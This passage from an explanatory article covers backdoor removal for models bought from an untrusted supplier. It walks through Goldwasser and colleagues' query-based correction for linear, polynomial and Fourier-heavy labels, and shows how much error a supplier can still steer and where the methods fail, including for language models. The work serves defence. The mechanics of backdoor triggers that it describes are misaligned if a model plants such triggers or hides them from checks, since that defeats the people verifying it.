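When labels are close to a linear function of real-valued inputs, the client picks two random points on a line through x, fits a line to the model's outputs at those points and reads off its value at x. The client repeats this and takes the median, which removes the influence of occasional wrong outputs. A random shift does not work here because the shifted point may fall outside the range of valid inputs.

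The points have to be chosen so that each one, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over all valid inputs. Suppose the inputs fill a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions, with x at its centre. If the client picked the second point uniformly along a radius, it would land within distance 1/2 of the centre half the time, although that region contains only 2^-100 of the volume. A supplier could corrupt the model's outputs throughout that region without any visible loss of accuracy. In the correct method, a point is within distance r of the centre with probability r^100, so nearly all points are close to the surface.

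This protection magnifies small errors. Both points are about 1 away from x but typically only 0.01 from each other, so extending the line through them back to x multiplies the model's errors by about 200. The theorem allows for a factor of 20n, or 2,000 here. The supplier can still control the result within that margin of error. If the noise in the true labels is benign, the client can measure this bias on some labelled examples and subtract it.

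The correction method saves little work on a linear task. It needs no labelled examples, but a client with a few thousand of them could fit a linear model without the supplier. The method saves more work on polynomials. A polynomial of degree 3 in 1,000 variables has about 168 million coefficients, while the method queries only four points on a line for each estimate. However, the error can grow by a factor of order (nd²)^d, where d is now the degree. In this case the factor is nearly a trillion, and a trained model is unlikely to be accurate enough to tolerate it.

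Some of this growth is unavoidable if the client relies only on queries. The function 1 − |x|², where |x| is the distance from the centre of the ball, has degree 2 and equals 1 at the centre. In 10,000 dimensions, its average over the ball is only 0.0002. A model that always outputs 0 is therefore very accurate whether the true function is this one or the constant 0, so the client cannot tell from querying the model whether the correct value at the centre is 1 or 0.

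### Rebuilding the whole model

The method of Goldwasser and colleagues for Fourier-heavy labels, mentioned earlier, replaces the whole model. A function of Boolean inputs is Fourier-heavy if its nonzero Fourier coefficients all have absolute value at least τ. The client proceeds as follows:

1. Query the suspicious model to find every set of input bits whose coefficient is at least about τ/2. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm does this efficiently.
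2. Estimate the true coefficient of each set from fresh labelled examples.
3. Build a new model from these estimates and discard the old one.

The method works if the suspicious model and the heavy function each have a mean squared error of at most (τ/6)². Every coefficient of the model is then within τ/3 of the corresponding coefficient of the heavy function. Sets that belong on the list have coefficients of at least 2τ/3 in the model, and all others have at most τ/3, so the supplier cannot add or remove sets. A backdoor in the suspicious model has almost no effect on the new model because the new model depends on the suspicious one only through this list.

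The lending policy a AND b has four coefficients of size 1/2. For yes-or-no labels, the theorem requires an error rate of at most (τ/12)², which is 0.17% for τ = 1/2. If the model is otherwise correct, the method removes any trigger that fixes at least ten input bits. But a decision tree of depth 10 can have coefficients as small as 1/512, and the theorem then allows at most one error per 38 million inputs. Confirming that accuracy with random tests would take over 100 million labelled examples.

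A suspicious model can still be very useful to the client, who can query it on any input. Suppose the true label is the parity of some of the input bits. If the client has only noisy random examples, finding those bits is the learning parity with noise problem, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. The client can find them quickly by querying a mostly correct model.

### What has to be true of the task

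None of these methods requires the client to trust the supplier. The client can check the model's average accuracy on a random sample, and the guarantee holds for every model that passes. The security assumption is about the true labels, which the supplier does not control.

The client must also know the input distribution to draw queries that look like ordinary inputs. The theorems assume that inputs are uniformly distributed, but real loan applications are not. A method that worked for every distribution could not be much more efficient than learning from labelled examples, because the client could draw a large labelled sample, treat it as the entire set of possible inputs, and answer all of the method's queries from it without using the supplier's model.

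Correction can also remove legitimate exceptions. If a tax rule is nearly linear but treats one rare kind of trust differently, the corrected model will apply the general rule to those trusts. The corrected model is designed not to depend on rare deviations in the delivered model, so it cannot preserve the legitimate ones. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore promise outputs that are accurate on average and independent of the supplier's choices, but not the correct label for every input.

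Random queries would also avoid ARC's difficulty with nonrandom triggers, because the correction works for every input, including one selected through a model's own reasoning. But the correction needs a rule for combining the answers to random queries into the answer to a given one. Linear functions and low-degree polynomials have such a rule, but no comparable rule is known for the open-ended tasks people give to language models. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether broader families of functions common in real data have a suitable structure, and whether a client who can read the model's weights could do better than one who can only query it.
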